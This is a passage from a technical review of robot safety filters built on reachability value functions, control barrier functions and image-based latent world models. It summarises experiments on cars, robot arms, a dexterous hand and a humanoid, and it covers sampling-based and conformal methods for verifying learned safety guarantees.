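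min{ l − B, ∂B/∂t + H(x, ∇B) + κB } = 0,

and it is Lipschitz for a finite horizon under the usual assumptions.

The car 30 metres from the wall shows how B differs from V. The table uses κ = 1 and a horizon of 3 seconds, long enough for the car to stop.

| Speed v (m/s) | V (m) | B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 30 |
| 21 | 2.4 | 28.5 |
| 21.5 | 1.1 | 15 |
| 21.9 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

Both functions reach zero at the same speed, but B stays high for longer and then falls much more steeply. A filter that uses B therefore intervenes later. At a steady 20 m/s, it intervenes about 28 metres from the wall, compared with 45 metres for the graded filter that uses V with the same κ.

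The correction is not always smooth, however. Where B is below l, the second expression in the equation is zero, so only the best control meets the condition. For the car, this means full braking from 28 metres onwards. The filter can allow gentler braking there if its κ is larger than the one used to calculate B.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator with a disturbance. The controller kept the system safe with κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.5, but brought it to its target only with 0.5. In a second test, a car had to reach a goal among obstacles. A filter that required safety forever kept the car from reaching it, while one that required safety only until the end of the task let the car arrive safely.

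### Barrier functions with kinks

B can have kinks, and so can V. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extend control barrier functions (CBFs) to such cases by using the touching test from the section on continuity. A continuous function h is a *viscosity CBF* if every smooth function φ that touches it from above at a state with h > 0 satisfies

max over u of ∇φ·f(x, u) ≥ −κh.

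The conveyor function fails this test near the edge. On the centre line, φ = 1 − x touches the function from above and falls at 1 per second whatever the robot does. The condition therefore requires h ≥ 1/κ, which is false close to the edge. No smooth function touches from above at the bottom of a valley, so the test imposes no condition there.

Hirsch and colleagues prove that a continuous function h passes the test exactly when, from any state x with h(x) > 0 and for any θ below 1, some control keeps h(x(t)) at or above θh(x)e^(−κt). This is the guarantee people want from a barrier function. The factor θ is there because a best control may not exist, only controls that come arbitrarily close to optimal. They also prove that the nonnegative functions that pass the test are exactly the control barrier-value functions that don't change with the horizon. So a continuous, undiscounted V that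 has stopped changing with the horizon passes for every κ, even where it has kinks.

The pointwise maximum of two viscosity CBFs is also a viscosity CBF. If one function certifies that a car can pass an obstacle on the left and another that it can pass on the right, their maximum certifies every state covered by either. The minimum need not be a viscosity CBF, because one function may require a left turn while the other requires a right turn.

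The theory doesn't include disturbances. It also guarantees only that a suitable control exists. To find that control, the quadratic programme still needs the value function to have a slope at every state.

### Learning barrier functions with and without reachability

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) uses the DeepReach method from the previous section to train a network on the equation for B, so the learned function is differentiable everywhere. The network also takes the rate κ as an input, so the user can change how conservative the filter is after training. On a car with three state variables, the learned safe sets overlapped with those from a grid solution by 97 to 98 per cent.

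Another approach is to learn a barrier function without solving a reachability problem. The designer marks some states as safe and others as unsafe, and a network learns a function that has the right sign on both groups and meets the barrier condition. Choosing the safe states is difficult. In their comparison, Kim and colleagues marked vehicles at least 0.2 metres beyond the collision distance of 0.4 metres as safe, regardless of heading. Two vehicles 0.6 metres apart that drive straight at each other can't turn away in time, so labelling them safe contradicts the barrier condition.

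In simulations with three vehicles and nine state variables, the method without reachability accepted starting states that led to a collision in 28 to 31 per cent of runs, compared with 0.8 to 2.2 per cent for the reachability network. A calibrated threshold removed these errors in the test, but the network then rejected 7 to 16 per cent of the starting states that led to safe runs.

They also ran three small wheeled robots for five minutes per setting. Each robot drove at constant speed towards a series of goals, and after a collision all three had to stop and turn away. One baseline used an exact grid solution for two vehicles and considered only the nearest neighbour.

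| Filter | Collisions per minute, κ = 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Goals per minute, κ = 0 / 0.5 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7.4 | 20.8 |
| Reachability network | 0.2 / 0.4 / 1.8 | 12.6 / 29.2 / 30.6 |
| Two-vehicle grid solution | 0 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 5.4 / 20.6 / 24.4 |
| Barrier learned without reachability | 2.6 / 4.2 / 6.0 | 14.0 / 19.6 / 16.0 |

On average across the three settings, the reachability network had about 5.3 times fewer collisions than the barrier learned without reachability and reached 1.5 times as many goals. These figures match the table but not the abstract, which gives 5.5 and 1.9. The result also depends on how well the designers chose the safe and unsafe states for the competing barrier.

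### Planning with the value function

A filter corrects only the current action, so it can block a bad plan without finding a better one. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (April 2026) argue that this often makes filters short-sighted or too conservative. Their controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Each plan must avoid failure along the way and end in a state with V ≥ 0.

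If V is exact and the first state is safe, the controller always has a valid plan. After taking the first action of its current plan, it can keep the rest. That plan ends in a safe state, from which the fallback policy can supply one more safe action.

The test system was a robot arm with 14 state variables, a heavy load and reduced motor torque. The arm had to reach a point without hitting a cylinder, and each planning step lasted 0.04 seconds. The graded filter used the same learned V. The table shows the percentage of 100 simulated trials that had no collision.

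| Steps planned ahead | Planning without V | With graded filter | With V at the end of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 70 | 83 | 81 |
| 10 | 81 | 88 | 84 |
| 12 | 83 | 90 | 84 |
| 15 | 84 | 82 | 88 |

V helped most when the plans were short. The new method was safer than the graded filter only at the longest horizon. In 72 of its 83 failures, the solver had first failed to find a plan that met the condition on V, even though the arm was still in the learned safe set. The learned V can change rapidly, which makes it hard for the solver to handle.

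On the real arm, the new method avoided a virtual obstacle in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the graded filter and 3 for planning without V. If the new method and the graded filter were equally safe, a lead this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Together with the simulations, these results are only weak evidence that planning with V is safer than filtering with it.

### Keeping a robot hand from dropping things

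The strongest evidence that a learned filter can work on complex hardware comes from a method that doesn't use a safety value function. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (October 2026) trained a controller for a 16-joint hand to move objects into requested positions. They then froze this controller and trained a second network to add a correction to its actions. In training, the second network receives a reward for every step without a drop. Larger corrections reduce this reward, and a setting that the user can change later determines by how much.

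They tested 4,800 goals on the real hand with a knife, a wineglass, a light bulb and a rubber duck, at six wrist angles. Each row below covers 1,200 goals.

| Object tracking | Filter | Goals reached (%) | Goals reached, strict tolerance (%) | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 95.2 | 75.6 | 16 |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5 | 67.2 | 4 |
| Wrist camera | No | 71.8 | 38.3 | 88 |
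| Wrist camera | Yes | 66.7 | 31.8 | 46 |

With the camera, the filter helped little with the wineglass, which still fell 40 times instead of 51.

They compared this filter with two reachability filters in simulation, using only the duck. Both reachability filters use a critic trained with the discounted safety equation. The graded version requires an action's value to be at least a fixed fraction of the fallback action's value.

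| Filter | Goals reached (%) | Drops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 9.1 |
| Learned correction | 91.3 | 4.5 |
| Graded, fraction 0.9 | 87.4 | 6.6 |
| Graded, fraction 0.95 | 82.0 | 4.8 |
| Switching | 79.3 | 8.2 |

The switching filter caused the largest reduction in goals reached and prevented few drops. A likely reason is that it hands over control too late. By the time the critic's estimate falls below the threshold, a slipping object may be impossible to catch. Discounting may also make the critic too optimistic. The learned correction avoids both problems because it trains directly on whether the object falls. But it provides neither a measure of how close the hand is to dropping the object nor a set of states that anyone could verify.

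### Are filters too conservative?

An exact V rejects only states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure, so the switching filter with ε = 0 is as permissive as a guarantee against that disturbance allows. Any further caution comes from the designer's choices, such as using a large threshold or a small κ, exaggerating the disturbance, or requiring safety long after the task ends. In the experiments above, changing these choices often recovered much of the lost performance. The three wheeled robots reached 12.6 goals per minute with κ = 0 and 30.6 with κ = 1, but they collided more often with κ = 1.

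The criticism is more convincing for systems where V is hard to learn. On the simulated hand, the graded filter reduced drops to about the level of the learned correction only by reaching 10 percentage points fewer goals. Planning with V doesn't remove the loss in performance either. In trials without a collision, the robot arm using eight-step plans was on average 0.40 metres from its goal with the new method and 0.41 metres with the graded filter, compared with 0.35 metres without V.

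Counting goals in a fixed test can also overstate how much a filter hurts performance, because the count gives little weight to what happens after a failure. The wheeled robots reached more goals with the reachability network at κ = 0.5 than without a filter, since each collision interrupted all three robots. In the robot hand tests, researchers put the object back after every drop, but in ordinary use there may be nobody to do this. With motion capture, in runs of 50 goals, the hand reached an average of 32 goals before its first drop without the filter and 43 with it.

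## What changes when the margin is learned from images?

The bag of sweets from the first section has no distance formula, because a robot's cameras don't show where every sweet is or how the bag will fold. But a person can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. A *latent safety filter* learns its margin from such judgements, and errors in both the labels and the images carry over to the filter.

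### From labelled frames to a value function

Nakamura and colleagues build the filter in three stages:

1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot, without safety labels. Its encoder turns camera images and joint readings into the latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next z.
2. They train the failure classifier on recorded frames that they have labelled as safe or failed. Its output is the margin l(z).
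3. Reinforcement learning finds V and a fallback policy inside the world model, using the discounted safety equation with l(z) as the margin.

The robot doesn't have to spill anything in the third stage, because the world model predicts the consequences of each action. However, the earlier recordings must include spills. For the bag of sweets, they consisted of 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills.

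Training uses the labels in a *hinge loss*. A safe frame adds max{0, δ − l(z)} to the loss, and a failed frame adds max{0, δ + l(z)}. With δ = 0.75, a safe frame with a margin of 0.5 adds 0.25, and one with a margin of 0.75 or more adds nothing. Without δ, the network could reach zero loss by returning 0 for every frame.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter, which used an overhead image and the car's heading, wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. A network trained on the true position and distance had error rates of 1.1 and 0.8 per cent respectively. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based fallback policy kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for the other network.

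After they removed all right turns from the world model's training data, the filter classified states as doomed if only a right turn could save the car. This error is conservative because the missing data showed a way to escape. If the data lack a hazard instead, V can be too high.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. During one recorded failure, l turned negative at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The table shows the results of 50 trials per method. The risk filter estimates a discounted probability of failure and blocks actions for which the estimate exceeds a limit.

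| Filter | Lifted safely (%) | Red block fell (%) | Not finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

On a real robot arm, the researchers deliberately trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15, a drop of 63.6 per cent. In three of the four remaining failures, less than 5 per cent of the sweets fell out. The filter did not hinder a policy that already lifted the bag safely.

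The original game assumes the worst-case disturbance, but the latent version averages the values of the possible next states that the world model predicts. Two equally likely outcomes with values of +1 and −0.5 average to +0.25, so the action looks safe even though it leads to failure half the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the equation could use the worst of several values instead of the average.

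### Why a classifier is a poor margin

A learned margin can satisfy the hinge loss by jumping from +0.75 on one frame to −0.75 on a nearly identical one. The labels don't reward intermediate values, so the learned margin tends to be close to a step function. A switching filter can still use such a margin because it mainly needs the right sign, but a graded filter also needs a measure of how much each action lowers V.

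Such a margin acts like a very tightly clipped distance and gives almost no warning. Suppose the braking car's margin rises from −1 to +1 between 0.1 metres inside the wall and 0.1 metres in front of it. At a steady 20 m/s, V then stays at 1 until 5 milliseconds before the last moment to brake. A filter that checks V every 0.1 seconds would usually read 1 at one check and −1 at the next. It could not brake gradually, whatever rate of decrease its designer permits.

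*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, published in November 2025, relates the steepness of V to that of the margin. Its method is called LatentCBF. The theorem concerns the 2019 discounted equation with known, deterministic dynamics:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max V(next state) }.

Let L_l, L_f and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the margin, of one step of the dynamics and of V. Take two states a distance D apart:

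- Their margins differ by at most L_l D.
- Under the same action, their next states are at most L_f D apart, so the values there differ by at most L_V L_f D. Choosing the best action for each state doesn't increase this bound.
- Taking the smaller of margin and next value gives a difference no larger than the larger of these two bounds.

Weighting the two parts of the equation by 1 − γ and γ gives

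L_V ≤ (1 − γ) L_l + γ max{ L_l, L_f L_V }.

If L_l is the larger term in the braces, the right-hand side equals L_l. If L_f L_V is larger and γL_f is below 1, solving for L_V gives L_l (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f). Together,

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

This step assumes, as the theorem does, that L_V is finite. The assumption is easy to remove because updating a candidate function that satisfies the bound gives another function that satisfies it. Value iteration starting from l therefore stays within the bound, and so does its limit.

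If neighbouring paths don't separate, L_f is at most 1 and V is no steeper than the margin. If they separate by 5 per cent per step, L_f is 1.05, and V can be up to 1.8 times as steep as the margin at γ = 0.9 and up to 20 times as steep at γ = 0.95. For this L_f, the theorem gives no bound above γ ≈ 0.952.

The bound shows that a gentle margin is enough for a gentle V under these conditions. It doesn't show that a steep margin always makes V steep, but this does happen wherever the best next value is at least l, because the equation then reduces to V = l. A robot backing away from a failure meets this condition, so any step in the margin there also appears in V.

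The theorem motivates the method but doesn't cover the experiments. The researchers trained with γ = 0.995, and at that value the theorem requires L_f to be below about 1.005. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions aren't guaranteed to hold in a learned latent space, and that contact between objects can make the dynamics much steeper.

### Training a gentler margin from the same labels

LatentCBF replaces the classifier's loss with a sum of three terms:

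- λ_w times the average margin of failed frames minus the average margin of safe frames. Reducing this term pushes the two groups apart.
- λ_gp times the average of (|∇l(ẑ)| − β)², which penalises slopes that differ from a chosen value β.
- λ_sign times the hinge loss with δ = 0, which penalises frames with the wrong sign.

The second term is the *gradient penalty*. The program draws one safe and one failed latent state and picks each point ẑ at random on the straight line between them. The margin therefore tends to rise steadily from failed to safe states. If two such states are 10 units apart and β = 0.1, the margin rises by about 1 between them. The first two terms come from Wasserstein GANs, a method for training image generators. They don't change if the same constant is added to every margin, so the third term is needed to put zero at the edge of the failure set.

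The paper gives the hinge loss for safe frames as min{0, δ − l(z)}. This would give a misclassified safe frame no penalty and would reward correct frames for ever larger margins. The minimum is almost certainly a misprint, since a hinge loss needs a maximum, as in the 2025 paper by Nakamura and colleagues.

The penalty discourages a steep margin but does not prevent one, and it applies only between safe and failed examples. The margin can still be steep elsewhere in latent space.

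Even with a smooth margin, the critic Q(z, a) can lack the training data it needs. It normally learns from actions that the fallback policy chose. If that policy never grasps the bag, the critic has little data for evaluating the nominal controller's grasps, which it must do once the filter is in use. LatentCBF therefore generates half of its imagined episodes with the nominal policy and half with the fallback policy. The training target for a nominal action assumes that the nominal policy also chooses the next one. This can make the value too low but, apart from fitting errors, not too high.

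Q isn't linear in the action, so the filter cannot use the quadratic programme from the previous section. For the robot arm, it instead evaluates 7,600 candidate actions, most of them blends of the nominal action, the fallback action and no motion. It selects the candidate closest to the nominal action among those that meet the limit on the decrease of V. If none does, it uses the fallback policy. The search takes about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the next latent state for each candidate would have been far slower, and doing so for 50 candidates exhausted the graphics card's memory.

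### What the gentler margin achieved

The simulated test used a car steering between two round obstacles, with camera images as input. The gradient penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The share of misclassified frames fell from about 3.1 to 1.6 per cent. But failed frames classified as safe, the more dangerous error, rose from 0.63 to 1.0 per cent of all frames.

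The next table shows how much the filters changed the turn rate when they intervened. Permitted turn rates range from −2 to 2. Without a filter, only 41 per cent of runs were free of collisions.

| Margin | Switching filter: average change | Graded filter: average change | Reduction (%) | Runs without collision, either filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13 | 97 |
| With gradient penalty | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45 | 100 |

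The 45 per cent reduction is relative to the switching filter with the same margin, which made larger changes than the switching filter with the classifier margin. The advantage is smaller when the two graded filters are compared directly, at 1.1 against 1.3, or about 15 per cent. With the classifier margin, changing the permitted rate of decrease barely affected the size of the interventions, as expected if V is flat and then drops.

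The robot test used the open bag again. The nominal policy was trained on both safe and unsafe grasps, and each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions. From one position the policy tended to grasp the closed end, from another it tended to grasp safely, and from the third it could do either.

| Filter | Success, unsafe start (%) | Success, safe start (%) | Success, mixed start (%) | Success, all (%) | Stalled, all (%) | Spilled, all (%) |
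|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 15 | 38 | 0 | 62 |
| Switching, with penalty | 10 | 100 | 5 | 38 | 62 | 0 |
| Graded, no penalty | 0 | 100 | 15 | 38 | 62 | 0 |
| Graded, with penalty | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall and completed the task no more often than the unfiltered policy. The graded filter without the penalty did no better. With the penalty, the filter steered the arm towards a safe grasp instead of only blocking the unsafe one. Most of the gain came in trials from the unsafe start. From the mixed start, the arm still stalled in 60 per cent of trials, partly because the filter moved it into positions that had not occurred in the nominal policy's training.

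There were no spills in 60 trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, and the trials covered only three starting positions. A separate test used a recorded unsafe lift that started with the gripper already holding the closed end. When trained without the mixed data, the filter allowed erratic motions, and spills occurred in 20 per cent of trials.

### What does the learned margin measure?

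The labels mark frames only as spilled or not spilled, so they don't rank one safe frame above another. That ranking comes from how the network interpolates between the examples. The gradient penalty makes the ranking change gradually but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

Distance in latent space is not physical distance either. A change in lighting could move z a long way, while a sweet sliding towards the mouth of the bag could barely move it. The slope β has no physical meaning because the researchers set it from the network's average slope at the start of training. A value of 0.3 therefore does not measure physical clearance, and designers have to tune the threshold for each system. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 for the real bag. LatentCBF used 0.2 for the car and 0.05 for a switching filter on the arm.

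In the worst case, the latent state omits the hazard entirely. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrated this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block sits in a random place and appears only in the camera image. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other.

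The world model's encoder received the images but hardly recorded the block. The latent states of a pair were typically about 0.001 per cent as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The filter rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. A smoother margin would not have helped, because any function of z returns the same value for the same z.

Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe examples must reject at least this share of the safe ones. They compared three encoders. Their filters used trained classifiers instead of cells, with thresholds set to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

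| Encoder | Overlap (%) | Scene pairs told apart (%) | Safe actions refused (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97 | 0 | 30 | 39 |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46 | 86 | 16 | 72 |

The planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals without a filter, but 48 per cent of all runs ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, the collision rate fell to 7 per cent. Adding the labels to the world model's training had little effect, which suggests that predicting the next latent state still largely determined what information the encoder kept.

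All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of unsafe actions overall, but the one without safety labels accepted 15 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. A filter with a low overall error rate can therefore have a much higher error rate for one kind of hazard.

The overlap depends on cell size, so it is useful for comparing encoders but not as an absolute score. The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier was trained. A classifier given the block's true position refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder. The study covers one maze and one world model, and its filters predict whether braking will work after the next action instead of learning V. The result about identical latent states still applies to V.

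### When the imagined future is wrong

Even if the latent state contains the hazard, the world model can predict the wrong motion, as Cao and Bansal found with the car and slippery zone described in the first section. Their remedy compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. The distance between them is the prediction error. Before accepting an action, the filter searches for the lowest V within a radius q of the predicted next state:

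V_low = the minimum of V(z) over all z with |z − ẑ| ≤ q.

A rule for adaptive conformal thresholds, explained in the next section, increases the radius after large errors and decreases it after small ones. An upper limit on the radius, set from test recordings, keeps the search from moving too far from states like those in the model's training data. The search moves down the slope of V, so it would make little progress on the flat parts of a step-like V. Cao and Bansal trained their margin with the LatentCBF method.

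Two existing warning signals failed in the slippery zone. The UNISafe filter treats a state as unsafe if several networks make different predictions about what happens next, but here their predictions agreed and were all wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching threshold by comparing the critic's value with its own training target. The value and the target came from the same faulty model, so they stayed consistent for several steps after the car sped up. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered it away in time.

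In hardware tests, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed elsewhere. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four filters under three conditions, for 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, only the new filter and UNISafe still did. When the images were ten frames (about 0.7 seconds) old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

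In one simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but was so cautious that it often left the task unfinished. The new filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than the filters without a disagreement signal.

The method can respond only after a prediction error has appeared, which may be too late. The error must also be visible in the latent state. With an encoder like the one in the maze, the predicted and observed states could match closely while the robot moved towards an obstacle that neither state represents.

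### Images as input, distance as margin

Three other studies from 2026 use images or scanner data as the input to V but take the margin from a measured distance. The margin therefore has meaningful units, but it covers only failures that a distance can describe.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a single filter trained to follow written constraints such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained vision-language model combines the camera images and the sentence into one latent state, so the same scene can have different values under different instructions. In simulation, when the arm had to move a block, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 per cent, but task success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent, and the share of dirt removed fell from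 62 to 6 per cent.

The sentence affected the filter's behaviour. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the object the nominal controller steered towards in 26 per cent of runs when the sentence named that object, and in 74 per cent when it did not. For objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so most of the difference disappeared.

Tabbara and colleagues had considered letting a vision-language model judge failures directly, which would have removed the need for a distance. They tested eleven models on 250 images that showed failures and 250 that did not. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, 76 per cent, but recognised only 56 per cent of the failures. A margin built from its answers would have been positive for the 44 per cent it missed. Several models classified almost every image as safe. Newer models may do better, but tests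 need to report missed failures separately from overall accuracy.

A filter trained on some robots may not work on a different one, because the same hand movement can make one robot's elbow hit an obstacle while another's misses it. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) therefore represent a robot as a list of its moving parts, with the position and velocity of each, and combine this list with camera and depth images. They simulated five two-armed robots, training on four at a time and testing on the fifth.

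Without a filter, 64.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision. With the filter, the rate fell to 39.8 per cent on robots from the training set and 49.8 per cent on the robot left out of training. The rate fell for four of the five robots when they were left out, including the only one with seven joints per arm rather than six. For the fifth, it rose from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent. Training on a single robot gave a collision rate of 54.4 per cent on the others, but the results varied so much between robots that the advantage of training on four is uncertain.

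The discount factor may explain some of the remaining collisions. Tabbara and colleagues used γ = 0.9 at 25 steps per second. If an arm approaches an obstacle at a steady speed and can't avoid it, the discounted value turns negative at most nine steps, or 0.36 seconds, before contact. The filter also takes 73 milliseconds per decision on their graphics card, while a real robot at 25 steps per second would need a decision within 40 milliseconds.

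Li tested a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre. In simulation, Li trained versions of the filter that used a camera, a laser scanner or both, then refined them with 157 recordings from the real robot. With each version, the robot had to walk around a bin in the same ten arrangements. Without a filter, it hit the bin every time.

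| Sensors | Collisions in simulation (%) | Real collisions before refinement (of 10) | Real collisions after refinement (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Laser scanner | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The camera version's performance dropped the most from simulation to reality, which is consistent with the difficulty of getting distances from images. Ten trials are too few to show whether adding a camera to the scanner helps. Versions that also used a world model to look one step ahead performed about the same.

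Avoiding a collision was also easier than staying out of the failure set, which covers everything within 1 metre of the bin's centre. After refinement, the robot with both sensors came within 0.68 metres of the centre on average, so the filter often let it enter the region it was trained to avoid. The extra distance in the margin kept these errors from causing collisions.

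## Which guarantees survive approximation?

The theorems in the earlier sections apply only to the exact value function V, but a network trained to approximate V computes a different function, V̂. A guarantee for a learned controller therefore needs either a bound on how far V̂ is from V or a proof that doesn't use V.

### What a small error does and doesn't guarantee

If V̂ exceeds V by at most ε at every state, then V is positive wherever V̂ is above ε, so all those states are safe. Underestimating V may leave some safe states out of this set, but every state in it is still safe.

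The hard part is finding ε. Nobody knows V for large systems, which is why people approximate it with a network. A low average loss doesn't bound the largest error, and neither does checking many states, because the largest error may occur at a state that wasn't checked.

Even a small ε guarantees only that some controller can keep the system safe. The robot usually uses the controller that follows the slopes of V̂, and those slopes can be wrong even if V̂ is accurate. Suppose the network for the braking car returns V + 0.1 sin(50v). Its error is never more than 10 centimetres, but at 20 m/s its slope in speed is +0.3 instead of −2.5, which wrongly implies that going faster is safer. The controller that maximises ∇V̂·f therefore leaves the brakes off, and the car hits the wall at 20 m/s.

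### Testing random states

Lin and Bansal (2022) avoid this problem in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* by testing the learned controller directly. They developed the test for DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method for training a network on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, but the test works for any V̂ and any controller.

Let δ be the highest V̂ among all states from which the learned controller fails. Every state with V̂ above δ is then safe under that controller, by definition. Computing δ exactly would mean searching the whole state space for the worst failure, so Lin and Bansal estimate it:

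1. Draw N random states from the set where V̂ is above the current threshold. At first, this set includes every state.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest V̂ among the failed starts and go back to step 1. If none fails, stop.

The designer chooses p, the share of unsafe states to tolerate in the final set, and β, the acceptable risk that the random sample is misleading. If N is at least (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1) and the procedure stops, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share p of the final set is unsafe.

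For p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 75,683 simulations per round. Making β, the risk of a misleading sample, a million times smaller adds only about 28,000 simulations, but making p, the bound on the share of unsafe states, ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

Lin and Bansal tried the procedure on a deliberately undertrained network for a car avoiding a disc of radius 0.25 metres. The procedure stopped after four rounds with a threshold of 0.37 metres. The remaining set met the chosen safety standard, but the poor network had made the required margin larger than the obstacle's radius.

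A single failed run with a high V̂ can raise the threshold for the whole state space. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* therefore allows some runs to fail. If k of N runs from a given set fail, the guarantee holds for any p that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true share of failing states is p. When it is below β, a share that large would almost never have produced so few failures.

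The paper derives this condition in two ways. *Scenario optimisation* treats each sampled state as a constraint and discards the k that fail. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out data to bound a model's errors, and it gives the full distribution of the safe share, which is Beta with parameters N − k and k + 1. The paper also proves that this kind of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation.

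A test with three vehicles and nine state variables used 3,684,118 simulations to check each set. When no failures were allowed, the largest set that passed covered 56 per cent of the state space, and at least 99.999 per cent of that set was guaranteed to be safe. Allowing failures enlarged the set to 81 per cent of the state space and lowered the guaranteed safe share only to 99.974 per cent, the value the formula gives for 731 failures with β = 10⁻¹⁶.

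The formula applies to one set chosen before the test. If a designer tries 1,000 thresholds on the same samples and keeps the largest set that passes, they have to multiply β by 1,000, which hardly matters if β is 10⁻¹⁶.

Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes of its own controller can enlarge the verified set further. In the paper, this retraining gives overcautious errors a thousandth of the weight of dangerous ones. For a required safe share of 99.99 per cent, the verified set for the three vehicles grew from 78.2 to 80 per cent of the state space. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, it grew from zero to 19 per cent.

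### A share of states is not a share of runs

The sampling guarantee applies to states drawn at random from the accepted set, but a robot in use doesn't visit states at random. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall up to 100 metres away, and the network overestimates V by 7.5 centimetres everywhere. With a threshold of zero, it accepts distances from 24.925 to 100 metres, and only 0.1 per cent of these are unsafe. But a switching filter takes over only when the car reaches the edge of the accepted set. If the nominal controller never brakes, every handover occurs in the unsafe 0.1 per cent, and the car hits the wall at 1.1 m/s.

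The designer could measure the relevant failure rate by drawing the test states from actual handovers. But that rate depends on the nominal controller, so the designer would have to repeat the test whenever that controller changed.

Neither paper's guarantee covers disturbances. A simulation can show that a controller fails against a particular disturbance, but not that it succeeds against every permitted one. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes* leaves worst-case disturbances to future work. A learned adversary could supply the disturbance in each simulation, but the guarantee would then hold only against that adversary.

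### Adjusting the threshold during operation

A test before deployment can't detect changes that happen later, so the filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adjusts its switching threshold while the robot is running. After each step, it records a *score*, which is how much the critic's estimate exceeded the training target computed from the next observation, or zero if it didn't.

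The filter adds a margin q to its threshold, chosen so that a fraction α_t of past scores exceed it. It then updates this fraction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + s(α − e_t).

Here α is the error rate the designer accepts and s is a step size. The error e_t is 1 if the latest score exceeded q, and 0 otherwise. An error lowers α_t, which tends to raise q and make the filter more conservative. If α_t drops below zero, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

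Adding up the updates gives a limit on the number of errors. After T steps, α_t has changed by s times the difference between αT and the number of errors. It can't fall below −s, because an infinite margin rules out further errors. The share of steps with errors is therefore at most

α + (α₁ + s)/(sT).

With α = α₁ = 0.2 and s = 0.05, the limit is 70 per cent after 10 steps and 20.5 per cent after 1,000. It holds even if the robot's surroundings change, because the argument does not depend on where the data come from.

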